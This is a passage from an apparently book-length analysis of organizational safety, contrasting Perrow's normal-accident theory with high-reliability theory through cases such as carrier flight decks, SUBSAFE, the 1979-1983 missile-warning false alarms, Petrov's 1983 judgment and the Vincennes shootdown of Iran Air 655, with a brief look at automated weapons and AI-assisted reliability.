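A carrier is formally a steep hierarchy, but its crew behaves quite differently during flight operations because events on deck happen too quickly for anyone to appeal up the chain of command.

Suppose a junior sailor sees a tow tractor roll into the landing area while a jet is on its final approach. The sailor has the authority and the duty to suspend operations immediately, without asking anyone. The landing signal officer, who watches each approach from beside the deck, waves the jet off, and the pilot climbs away to try again. Other aircraft circle or divert. Senior officers, who know how much fuel each plane has and what else is due to fly, then decide when to resume. They may later criticize the sailor's judgment, but they don't punish a wrong call, and they often praise a right one in public.

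According to Roberts, managers watch such decisions and step in only when they see something about to go wrong. High-reliability theorists offer this arrangement as the answer to Perrow's dilemma over central and local control. Senior people settle in advance who may stop the deck and what everyone does next, which produces the immediate, uniform response that tight coupling requires. Because complexity also requires local judgment, the person nearest the trouble decides when to stop. That person can stop the deck without understanding the trouble, which is the slowest part of correcting it.

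Leveson and colleagues accept that this works on a carrier but regard it as a special case. The sailor can only move the system towards a safe state, and there is usually little other traffic near the ship. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly towards an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The pilot and any single controller may not know enough to prevent that, so airports have to deal with it beforehand through procedures and layout.

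This objection matters a great deal for weapons. It is easy to give everyone the authority to stop only where stopping does little harm. Holding fire is safe if the object on the screen is an airliner, but it may lose the ship if the object is a missile, and the person who can stop the firing may not know which it is.

### The five habits and the time they take

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study how organizations behave, turned the carrier findings and similar work into advice for managers. In their article *Managing the Unexpected*, they argue that dealing with small daily surprises is among the most valuable things an organization can do, because neglected ones can grow into damaging crises. The five habits they recommend take very different amounts of time.

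Preoccupation with failure is the slowest of these habits. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, explains that these organizations study every near miss and treat a spell without failures as a sign that they have stopped looking hard enough. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a handout on the same habits, describes people who "assume that each day will be a bad day". On a carrier, each written flying rule forbids something that once went wrong. Turning a near miss into a new rule, or into a story that sailors retell on other ships, can take months. But carrier crews did not have to report a wrong arresting-gear setting if somebody corrected it in time, so nobody kept a record of these near misses, which this habit depends on.

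Reluctance to simplify takes hours or days. Officers from many units plan the next day's flying by arguing, in person and by phone, over the competing demands of the mission, training, maintenance and weapons. Each resists demands that would endanger his own unit. A senior officer settles the matter by direct order only if they deadlock, which is rare, so several views of the plan remain under discussion long enough for someone to spot a problem.

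Sensitivity to operations can work in seconds. During a landing, almost everyone involved talks and listens on several channels at once. The chatter sounds incoherent to an outsider, but experienced crew members listen for anything that departs from the routine and react almost instantly. They can do so only because they have heard the routine many times.

Commitment to resilience means being able to keep operating after something fails. The carrier has no duplicate of its Combat Direction Center, from which officers direct the ship in combat, but each of the center's tasks has a backup elsewhere on the carrier or on nearby ships. Many officers know several jobs, and the bridge team normally works below capacity so that the others can take on a missing person's tasks. After months of training, a handover may take seconds or minutes.

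The fifth habit, deference to expertise, allows the waved-off landing, again within seconds. Even that is slow beside some machines.

### SUBSAFE

The American submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, shows what can be achieved when most of the safety work is done before the danger arises. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. The last, the Thresher, sank with 129 people on board in April 1963. Navy investigators thought that a pipe joint had probably failed and that seawater had sprayed onto electrical equipment, shutting down the reactor. The crew then tried to surface by blowing the water out of the ballast tanks, but ice probably blocked the air lines.

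That sequence looks much like one of Perrow's system accidents, with small failures combining faster than the crew could deal with them. The Navy responded mainly by improving the equipment for surfacing in an emergency and by certifying submarines for full-depth diving only when records showed that workers had used the right materials in critical parts and had done and tested the work correctly. Auditors check the boats and the shipyards.

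Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told a congressional committee in October 2003 that the Navy had lost only one submarine since SUBSAFE began, the Scorpion in 1968, and that it had not been certified. Before 1963, the Navy had lost about one submarine every three years, a rate that would have meant about 13 losses between 1963 and 2003. This comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's success, because many of the early losses involved the much cruder boats of the 1910s and 1920s. Still, Leveson and colleagues called the programme astoundingly successful, and in 2009 they counted 45 years without a loss caused by a failure of hull integrity.

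The record appears to have held since, despite two severe collisions with undersea mountains. The San Francisco hit one at high speed in 2005, killing one sailor, but the boat surfaced and reached port. The Connecticut hit one in 2021 and also surfaced. The Navy scrapped the Miami after a shipyard worker set it on fire in 2012, but that fire has little bearing on SUBSAFE's record because the program covers flooding and recovery from flooding.

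Leveson and colleagues attribute part of the success to the narrow aim of keeping water out. This rarely conflicts with other goals, because a flooded submarine is useless for any mission. The Navy also doesn't have to make a profit or beat a competitor to market. For an air-defence crew, however, holding fire to protect friendly aircraft can conflict with protecting the ship.

### Are carriers a fair test?

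Leveson and colleagues argue that the carriers don't refute Perrow. Aircraft can usually wait, try again or divert, especially in peacetime, so the designers have built slack into the system. Carrier technology also changes slowly. They quote La Porte and Paula Consolini, who wrote that people in high-reliability organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". If so, few interactions are hidden, and the system isn't complex in Perrow's sense. Dulac and colleagues conclude that the safety of such simple, loosely coupled operations supports Perrow. They also question how safe the operations are, since the accident rate for carrier landings is higher than for many other high-risk activities.

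This is a strong objection, but it treats coupling as a single property of the whole ship. A jet about to touch down cannot pause, and a wrong cable setting takes effect almost at once. But because jets can circle, each landing is less tightly coupled to the next. The carriers therefore show that people can work reliably inside a tightly coupled step if there is slack around it. They are much weaker evidence about systems in which every step is tightly coupled, such as a chain of automatic launches.

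A second criticism is that the carriers' safety record came in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather without serious consequences. Rochlin and colleagues' account partly answers this. The carriers packed their decks with as many aircraft and spares as possible to preserve their fighting strength, which made moving the aircraft more dangerous, and officers negotiated every day over how to balance safety against the mission. But the researchers agreed that war shifts the balance towards risk, and they observed the carriers only in peacetime.

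Leveson and colleagues also argue that reliability and safety are different things. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft, was lost although every part met its specification. Its legs produced an expected burst of false signals as they unfolded. As designed, the software treated these signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines too early. More people checking each part would have found nothing broken. Extra checks help against random failures and slips, such as a mistyped weight, but do little against a mistake in the design.

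High-reliability theorists have replied mainly by narrowing their claims. According to Bourrier, La Porte denied in 1994 that his work competed with Perrow's, and said it could be seen as a follow-up. Rochlin would have preferred the label "reliability-seeking", since "high reliability" suggests a fixed standard that an organization has met. The group had never claimed its sample was representative, because it chose organizations that already performed well. Roberts concedes that most research in the field still chooses organizations this way, and that the original studies covered units within larger organizations.

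These replies are honest, but without a poorly run carrier for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the record the five habits produced. People who study only good ships will miss the habits that failed elsewhere. Perrow also accused the researchers of getting too close to the crews to judge them. Bourrier points out in their defence that Perrow and Sagan worked largely from documents written after things had gone wrong. People who study only accidents will miss the many errors that somebody caught.

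Leveson and colleagues propose starting with the losses that a system must prevent. Engineers turn each loss into a constraint, for example that pilots in a combat zone must be able to tell friend from foe. They then ask who or what enforces the constraint, from the software up to the legislature, and what feedback shows that it is working. Every controller, human or automatic, acts on a model of the situation, and accidents often follow when that model no longer matches reality, as when the lander's software registered a landing in mid-air.

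Researchers have applied a method called STAMP to an American missile-defence system, among other things. When they modelled NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, trying to speed up development improved the schedule by less than 2 percent, because rushed work had to be redone, and made the resulting design much less safe. This was a simulation, but it suggests that haste can tighten coupling years before a machine is switched on, because engineers have less time to find hidden interactions.

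### One navy, uneven results

The Enterprise had no recorded arresting-gear loss, yet around the time of the study it ran onto a rock off San Diego. The grounding happened in a training exercise, although Dulac and colleagues list it among the effects of combat. Rochlin and colleagues thought it might have happened partly because the Navy had combined two exercises into one. Roberts observed that the bridge, which worked by more formal rules than the flight deck, would have benefited from the flight deck crew's freedom to call a halt.

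Good habits can also lapse quickly. In 2001 the submarine Greeneville surfaced beneath a Japanese training ship near Hawaii, and nine people died. According to a newsletter article from APSF (2003), an American foundation for safety in anaesthesia, the sonar operator and a technician did not question their captain's actions, although their jobs required it. The article describes the boat as having gone from high to low reliability within hours.

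The collision of the destroyer John S. McCain is the clearest example of poor reliability in the same navy. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, as the ship approached Singapore through heavy traffic, the captain saw the helmsman struggling to manage both steering and speed, and ordered the crew to move the speed control to the next console. By mistake they moved the steering as well, and the helmsman reported that he had lost it. The steering still worked from the other console. The sailor there slowed only one of the two propellers, because their controls were not linked, and the ship swung faster towards a tanker. The ships collided about three minutes after the helmsman's report, and ten sailors died.

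The US National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the Navy's poor oversight, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. The bridge team had slept less than five hours on average in the previous day, and some were on loan from a cruiser with different steering controls. The console allowed sailors at one station to take over the steering without agreement from those at the other. The Navy later decided to replace the console's touch-screen throttles with physical ones. The US Government Accountability Office found that 37 percent of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan, including the McCain's, had expired by June 2017.

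High-reliability theorists can explain most of this as a failure to train, rest and certify crews. Perrow's theory fits the console, where one action had a second effect that nobody noticed. *Machine Failing* argues that the decisive mistakes came earlier, when the Navy developed and bought the console. The crew had three minutes, far longer than anyone gets during a carrier landing, but they misunderstood what was wrong and didn't follow the emergency procedure for lost steering. So flight-deck habits don't automatically spread to other crews, and a new automated weapon could end up with a crew like the McCain's.

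### Before the machine acts, and while it acts

Dietterich, a computer scientist, proposes that people and AI systems together form a high-reliability organization. The software would monitor its own behaviour, its surroundings and the human team for anomalies and near misses. It would combine several different models to reduce the effect of any one model's errors, and pass each problem to the person best able to handle it. It could halt operations if it detected overconfidence or declining attention in the team.

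He offers this as a direction for research and reports no trials. Several models trained on similar data may make the same mistake, which would be a common-mode failure. An automatic halt also has the same problem as the waved-off landing, since it is a safe default only where stopping is safe. But the proposal does address the time limit, because software can detect and stop a fault in milliseconds if its designers have specified what to look for.

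Dietterich also argues that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it cannot be reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and found 234 people wanted on warrants, but they also got 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of the alarms were wrong. A control room with time to check each match could cope with that error rate, but an officer using the same software on a body camera could not when facing someone who may be armed.

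Most of an organization's chances to control a fast weapon therefore come before the weapon acts. Engineers can remove hidden links between functions, like those in the McCain's console. Testers can look for combinations of ordinary signals that the software misreads, and inspectors can refuse to certify the weapon until the evidence is complete. Commanders can limit where the weapon operates, how long it stays active and how many shots it may fire before somebody approves more. Crews can practise until they recognize a fault quickly and stop the weapon without waiting for permission.

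During the action, people can do much less. With minutes, they can question a reading, consult someone who knows the system, or switch to a backup. With a few seconds, they can carry out a response they have already practised, such as a halt. With less than a second, they can do nothing, and only limits built in beforehand can stop the next shot.

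## Missile-warning false alarms, 1979 to 1983

Officers watching for a nuclear attack during the Cold War had slightly more time to correct a mistake than a carrier crew has during a landing. A land-based missile took half an hour to arrive, but American radars of the 1960s gave only three to seven minutes' warning of a missile fired from a submarine off the coast, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary.

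*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes the buffers in this system. NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command inside a mountain in Colorado, received data from satellites, which detected the heat of a rocket motor, and from radars, which tracked the missile. A natural effect that caused a false reading in one kind of sensor was unlikely to cause one in the other. NORAD sent its results to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and to the Pentagon's main and alternate command posts. These three also received some data directly from the sensors.

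When a reading looked odd, duty officers at the four posts discussed it by telephone in a missile display conference. If the threat might be real, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officials such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The president joined only at the last stage, a missile attack conference. In 1979 the officers held 78 display conferences about possible threats, on top of 1,544 routine ones. Hart and Goldwater list four alarms in 1979 and 1980 that reached the second stage, and no alarm had ever reached the third.

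One of the four came on 3 October 1979, when a West Coast radar reported a rocket body falling out of orbit as a submarine missile heading for the sea off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, was on the call. Odom (1979) noted in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the rules required the Pentagon to bring in the Secretary of Defense and other top officials, but the duty officers considered doing so instead of doing it at once. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* quotes his remark that the experience made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

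### November 1979: a test appears as an attack

Five weeks later, on 9 November, a simulated Soviet attack that staff had been using to test new computers appeared on NORAD's live warning display. The system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, where screens showed some 1,400 incoming missiles.

Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained the alarm to Carter in a memorandum filed with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated. But within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the display conflicted with the sensors. It showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. A threat assessment conference rejected the warning less than six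 minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to formally judge that no attack was under way, which may be the time to a later step.

By then ten fighters had taken off, and the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war had left without him. Accounts differ on whether the alarm also reached the nuclear forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes missile crews on heightened alert and bomber crews going to their planes. Brown, who had better access to the facts but also a reason to be reassuring, told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force.

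The most famous detail is also uncertain. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 fits June better, because the fault that day filled the screens with twos and zeros, but 250 fits neither alarm.

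Nobody established exactly how the test data got onto the live display. The press reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. But Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after four months of tests that his staff could not reproduce the failure and that the cause might have been a person, a computer or both.

Brown had assured Carter that it could not happen again, because nobody would connect the test computer without warning everyone first. In March 1980, test data was mistaken for real data twice in two days. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a computer at a new radar site treated a simulated target as real on 5 March, and the next day an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position because of a mistaken instruction. The precautions had not kept test data out of the system, but they had made it much easier to recognize. On the second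 occasion, everyone involved had received 72 hours' notice of the test and recognized the error at once. No forces reacted either time.

### June 1980: the faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a failing chip in the equipment that prepared them began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. The following times come mainly from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter.

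| Time after the first false display | Events |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, and soon 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer opens a missile display conference |
| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference that followed comes to an end |
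| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

SAC telephoned NORAD near the start and learned that NORAD had no sign of missiles. NORAD's screen received its data by a different route, so the false numbers never appeared there, and its staff could not see what they were sending to others. The officers also noticed that the posts had different numbers and that the pattern made no sense. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles that had already landed. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the right people had recognized the data as false within two or three minutes.

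The alarm nevertheless continued to have effects for half an hour. Hart and Goldwater report that the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to close the incident by letting everyone know there was no threat. But standing procedures also required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff when such a conference was called. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming, and it stayed up for several hours. This is a clear example of Perrow's hidden interactions, because the safety procedure the officer used to end the alarm also led to the aircraft's launch.

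Engineers then added a program to stop false messages of this kind. On 6 June NORAD ran the same equipment to find the source of the fault. The false data returned, the new program didn't stop them, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time the alert ended after 17 minutes.

NORAD later stopped using attack messages as line checks and installed a screen that showed what it was sending. A Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive records that the Joint Chiefs also forbade any movement of forces in response to computer-generated warnings until direct sensor data had confirmed the threat. This added a buffer, but bombers that wait for confirmation have less time to escape if the attack is real.

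### September 1983: Petrov's doubt

The public record of the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 is much thinner. Most of the story comes from Stanislav Petrov, chiefly from a 1999 interview with David Hoffman of the *Washington Post*. Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, the computer indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more.

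The timing was bad because Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) describes a 1990 American intelligence review, which concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" in 1983.

Petrov had less to go on than the Americans had. Soviet ground radars showed nothing, but they could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, so the lack of a detection in the first minutes was weak evidence of a false alarm. The missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and within about five minutes he told his superiors that the alarm was false. He recalled a "funny feeling in my gut", but he also knew that the satellite system was new and had learned to expect an American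 first strike to involve far more than five missiles. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* describes an earlier false alarm with a natural cause, in 1960, when an American radar in Greenland misidentified the moon rising over Norway as dozens of Soviet missiles.

Petrov could not launch anything. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Petrov alone prevented a war, since the officers above him would also have had to believe the warning. That seems right, but it doesn't settle what they would have done in September 1983 if he had told them the attack was real. Petrov's best argument against the warning, that it showed too few missiles, also depended on luck. If the fault had shown 1,400 missiles, as NORAD's display did in 1979, the size of the attack would have been a reason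 to believe it.

### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared what each theory would predict about American nuclear forces with evidence from interviews and declassified documents. His main cases were the alerts during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a bomber crash in Greenland in 1968, and the warning failures of 1979 and 1980.

Sagan chose nuclear forces because they were a hard case for Perrow's theory. They had plenty of money, strict discipline and every reason to fear a mistake, and they had never had an accidental nuclear detonation or started an accidental war. If the high-reliability view was right about any organization, it should have been right about this one. Since both theories could explain a clean record, Sagan looked for near misses and asked what had caused and ended them.

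He found many more than he had expected. On 28 October 1962, for instance, operators of a radar in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida, near Tampa. A test tape simulating such an attack had been running just as a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators had confused the two. NORAD could be sure the report was wrong only when no explosion followed. In 1979 NORAD again mistook test data for an attack, which does not fit well with a theory that predicts such organizations will learn.

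Sagan's most original argument was about backups. From 1961 SAC kept a B-52 bomber circling near the warning radar at Thule, in Greenland. If the base suddenly went silent, the crew could look down and tell SAC whether the Soviets had destroyed it or a communications link had broken. On 21 January 1968 foam cushions near a heating vent on the bomber caught fire. The crew bailed out, and the plane crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium. There was no nuclear explosion, and the bombs' design made one very unlikely.

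But the pilotless bomber could have crashed into the radar. SAC would then have simultaneously lost contact with the base and with the aircraft meant to explain such a loss. The two were supposed to be independent sources of information, but one cabin fire could have disabled both, which is a common-mode failure. The result would have looked like the surprise attack that the aircraft was there to confirm or rule out. Planners missed this interaction because they thought of the bomber as an observer of the base and overlooked that it was also a heavy aircraft carrying bombs nearby. An unarmed aircraft could presumably have kept watch just as well.

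The line checks of 1980 had the same defect on a smaller scale. NORAD sent a stream of empty attack warnings to make its communications more reliable, and a faulty chip filled them with twos. Without the checks, the chip could not have caused a false alarm in this way.

Sagan also gave more weight than Perrow had to group interests, which he thought kept organizations from learning. At NORAD, for example, staff had asked for a separate computer for testing before November 1979, and their superiors refused for lack of funds. After the alarm they got a $16 million separate test facility, according to the General Accounting Office's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) (GAO), a report by Congress's auditors. Pentagon officials told the public about a 46-cent chip, although Brown told Carter that the suspect chip had not failed again in tests. Blaming the chip was convenient because it spared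 whoever had decided to send line checks in the form of attack warnings. Brown wanted to be "brutally honest internally" while making repairs with a minimum of publicity.

The record is more mixed than this suggests. NORAD launched ten fighters in November 1979 but none in June 1980. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who became a critic of nuclear policy, wrote that warning failures continued after 1980 but no longer triggered alerts. The GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony from 1985, also reports that false events had not stopped. The command seems to have become much better at handling false warnings than at preventing them. High-reliability theorists can fairly call this learning, because commitment to resilience is one of the five habits they describe.

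### What the near misses prove

Officials drew opposite lessons from the false alarms. Brown told Carter that the 1979 alarm was reassuring, because the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". Hart and Goldwater thought the United States had "in no way" come close to nuclear war in June 1980. The GAO wrote in 1981 that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and testified four years later that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

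The absence of war cannot show that the risk was tolerable. If each of the four alarms that reached a threat assessment conference had carried an even chance of disaster, which nobody believes, all four would still have ended safely about 6 percent of the time. Using the 147 display conferences about possible threats between January 1979 and June 1980 helps somewhat, but 147 safe outcomes are still just about compatible with a 2 percent chance of disaster in each. At that rate, one would expect a nuclear war roughly every six months. The argument therefore has to rest on how many independent checks remained when each alarm stopped.

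By that measure the American alarms look fairly safe. Satellite and radar data contradicted the displays from the start, and no one had convened the final conference or woken the president. The 1983 case is the most worrying of the three because there was little except Petrov's judgment between the false reading and the Soviet high command.

Sagan answered that the remaining checks might have worked less well in other circumstances. The National Security Archive summarizes two of his examples. A political crisis would have made officers readier to believe the screens, and a Soviet missile test at the same moment would have given the sensors something real to detect. Such a coincidence was plausible. On 15 March 1980, nine days after the switch error in Australia, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in an exercise, and one seemed at first to be heading for the United States. If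 the two events had fallen on the same day, the satellites would have detected launches instead of nothing.

Officers can also become too ready to dismiss alarms. Each false alarm gives them practice in doubting warnings, and that doubt is a useful buffer only when the warning is false. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, saw a "complacency" about handling false alarms that disturbed him. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have coped with a real attack that began with stray data.

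Sagan, La Porte and Perrow debated Sagan's book in a 1994 journal symposium. In "A Strawman Speaks Up," La Porte complained that Sagan had credited his group with a general theory of safety it had never proposed. Perrow sided with Sagan and thought the book had improved his own theory. In his view, complexity and coupling explain how a small failure spreads, but explaining why leaders leave the system as it is requires looking at power and interests. Sagan called for a political theory of reliability that would consider conflicts over safety and who gets the blame.

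Critics also say that Perrow's theory cannot be refuted, because a near miss seems to confirm it and a safe record does not count against it. This criticism is weaker against Sagan's version, which makes claims that the archives could have contradicted. If he had found that backups never caused trouble and that commands promptly reported and fixed their errors, he would have had to conclude in favor of the high-reliability view. That view is also hard to refute, since its defenders can always say that an organization that failed was never highly reliable.

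### If the response had been automatic

An automated system that required satellite and radar data to agree would have rejected the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 faster than the officers did. For these faults, it would have been the better safeguard. A weapon that relied only on NORAD's display would have fired at once in November 1979, about a minute before anyone noticed the anomalies, but no competent engineer would build one.

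It is hard to know the right cross-check beforehand. After 3 June 1980, engineers knew what the false data looked like and wrote a program to catch it, but the program failed to do so three days later. The duty officers caught the fault both times, using clues that nobody had listed for them, such as data showing that missiles had already landed when no one had noticed any impacts. In 1983, a program that trusted the satellites would have accepted the attack as real. One that waited for the radars would have held fire, but a government afraid of losing its missiles on the ground might refuse to wait the several extra minutes. American planners felt this pressure too. President Reagan signed a directive that kept the option of launching on warning, partly to leave Moscow "uncertain" (National Security Archive, 2019).

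The Soviet Union later built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to retaliate if an American strike killed its leaders. It could act only under certain conditions, including a loss of contact with the leadership and nuclear explosions on the ground, and even then a few officers in a bunker had to launch the rockets that would transmit the order. As described, it would not have reacted to any of the three false alarms, because there were no explosions. Automation that requires physical evidence of an attack may be less dangerous than a hurried human decision based on a warning.

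An automatic response to warning would have removed the chance to take a small step and then reverse it. On 3 June, SAC took less than two minutes to order its crews to start their engines, before everyone had recognized the data as false. The order did no harm because the crews could switch the engines off and the Soviet Union did not respond. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and start a chain reaction. An official would not rule it out, saying, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

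## Aegis warships: the Vincennes in 1988 and the Gettysburg in 2024

Like the duty officers of 1980, officers on a warship may have only minutes to judge a contact on a screen. They then have to decide whether to fire. Two American cruisers, the Vincennes in 1988 and the Gettysburg in 2024, fired at aircraft that were no threat to them. Both carried Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships against many attackers at once.

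Aegis tracks aircraft and ships by radar, assigns each contact a track number, calculates its course, speed and altitude, and automatically shares the results with nearby ships. It can also match weapons to targets and run the firing sequence. In 1988 it could not distinguish between types of aircraft, so people did that in the ship's combat information centre. They relied partly on identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment that queries an aircraft's transponder by radio and reads the code it sends back. Military aircraft have their own reply mode but can also use the one airliners use. In the 1988 case a person identified the aircraft and the captain turned the firing key, so there was a human in the loop.

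### Iran Air flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. According to *The Fog of War*, an official Navy history (Cox, 2018), the ship had crossed into Iranian waters to reach them, against standing orders. Four minutes after it opened fire, an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. The half-hour flight to Dubai left 27 minutes late.

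The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's recorded data and the crew's testimony. The radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. About three minutes into the flight, another operator saw an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply in the military mode. American intelligence associated the reply's code with Iran's F-14 fighters, and the operator announced an F-14.

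Captain Will Rogers learned of the possible threat at about this point. He decided to fire roughly three minutes and 40 seconds later, and for most of that time he was watching the gunboats. His forward gun had jammed, and the sharp turn to aim the other gun threw books and equipment off the desks around him.

Rogers told his superior that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The superior agreed, provided that the ship warned the aircraft first, but had no time to check the identification. The ship sent warnings on two distress frequencies but not on the ones air traffic controllers used. The pilot didn't answer. Nobody knows whether he heard the warnings or realized that "unidentified aircraft on course 207" meant him. At 20 miles Rogers held fire because his crew had detected none of the radar signals he expected from a fighter. Shortly after the aircraft came within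 15 miles, he heard that it was descending and decided to fire within 20 or 30 seconds. Two missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship, killing all 290 people on board.

### A descent that never happened

The airliner had been climbing the whole time. The ship's computers recorded the flight second by second, and the investigators compared the tapes with what crew members remembered.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitudes that crew members remembered |
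|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 22 miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 and 11,000 feet |
| 10 miles, at launch | 12,950 feet | 6,000 to 10,000 feet |

The tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily, stayed inside its 20-mile-wide corridor and sent only the civilian code that the control tower had given it. They also show that the correct altitude was available on small readouts at several consoles, including one directly in front of the officer who advised Rogers on air defence. The four large displays that the two men shared could not show altitude live. An operator could tell from the small readouts whether an aircraft was climbing only by reading a number, remembering it and comparing it with the next one.

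The explanation for the crew's error is a reconstruction. The military IFF reply appeared on a separate indicator and never in the main system. The operator had pointed that indicator at Bandar Abbas, and it would follow a departing aircraft only if someone moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far, so the reply may well have come from a fighter on the ground. General George Crist, who reviewed the report, said only that this was plausible.

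The false descent is harder to explain. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of an attack reject data that does not fit. *Machine Failing* cites later studies that attribute the error more to information overload and awkward displays. It also mentions a simpler possibility, that somebody mistook the shrinking distance for a shrinking altitude.

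The best-known explanation concerns the track number. The Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474, and the frigate Sides, which was working with the Vincennes, reported it as track 4131. The computers identified the two tracks as the same aircraft and kept 4131. The number 4474 was then reassigned to an American jet that was descending towards a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Cox states as fact that Rogers asked about 4474 and received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner.

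The investigation's timeline supports part of this. It shows that the number changed and that one operator called up 4474 for five seconds about two minutes before the launch, when the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although it was about 380. But the distant aircraft was at 11,900 feet when the operator looked, and the number disappeared from the system 40 seconds later, before the reports of a descent reached Rogers. The tapes could not show what Rogers and his air-defence adviser did at their own consoles. The swap probably caused some confusion, but nobody has proved that it produced the fatal report.

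It is also uncertain whether the report caused the shootdown. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. He thought the F-14 label made little difference either, because without it the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile". If he was right, the default label did more harm than any of the errors, since it left the airliner's crew a few minutes to show that the plane was harmless. The Vincennes crew also had little experience of this kind of mistake. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners.

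### What each theory explains

Perrow's theory fits the unplanned interactions. A layer of air, a hand-moved indicator and probably a parked fighter combined to give an airliner a military identity. Two ships' computers reconciled their records and changed a track number that people were still using aloud. A change in the crew's organization had a similar effect. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, where the officer also had to talk to headquarters by radio. A less experienced officer took over the old post, so a change meant to give Rogers better advice also removed a second check on what the operators were shouting.

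The case fits less well with Perrow's later definition, which requires everyone to be trying very hard to play safe. By Cox's account, the gunboats were not attacking any merchant ship when Rogers went after them, and they had fired only a short burst near his helicopter, probably as a warning. His pursuit took the ship towards a busy airfield, where Aegis's long-range radar could no longer give the crew much time to react. The airliner was approaching at about six miles a minute. Its speed and the short distance set the deadline, and the speed of the ship's computers hardly mattered.

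High-reliability theorists would look at the crew's training and communication. The Navy had rated the crew at its highest level of readiness, but the ship had left a fleet exercise early to deploy and had missed two others that ships bound for the Gulf normally complete. Too many operators were talking on the main internal circuit. One officer saw the aircraft climbing, jumped up and told Rogers it was possibly an airliner. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard, but the warning had no further effect, whereas on a carrier's deck one person's warning is enough to stop a landing.

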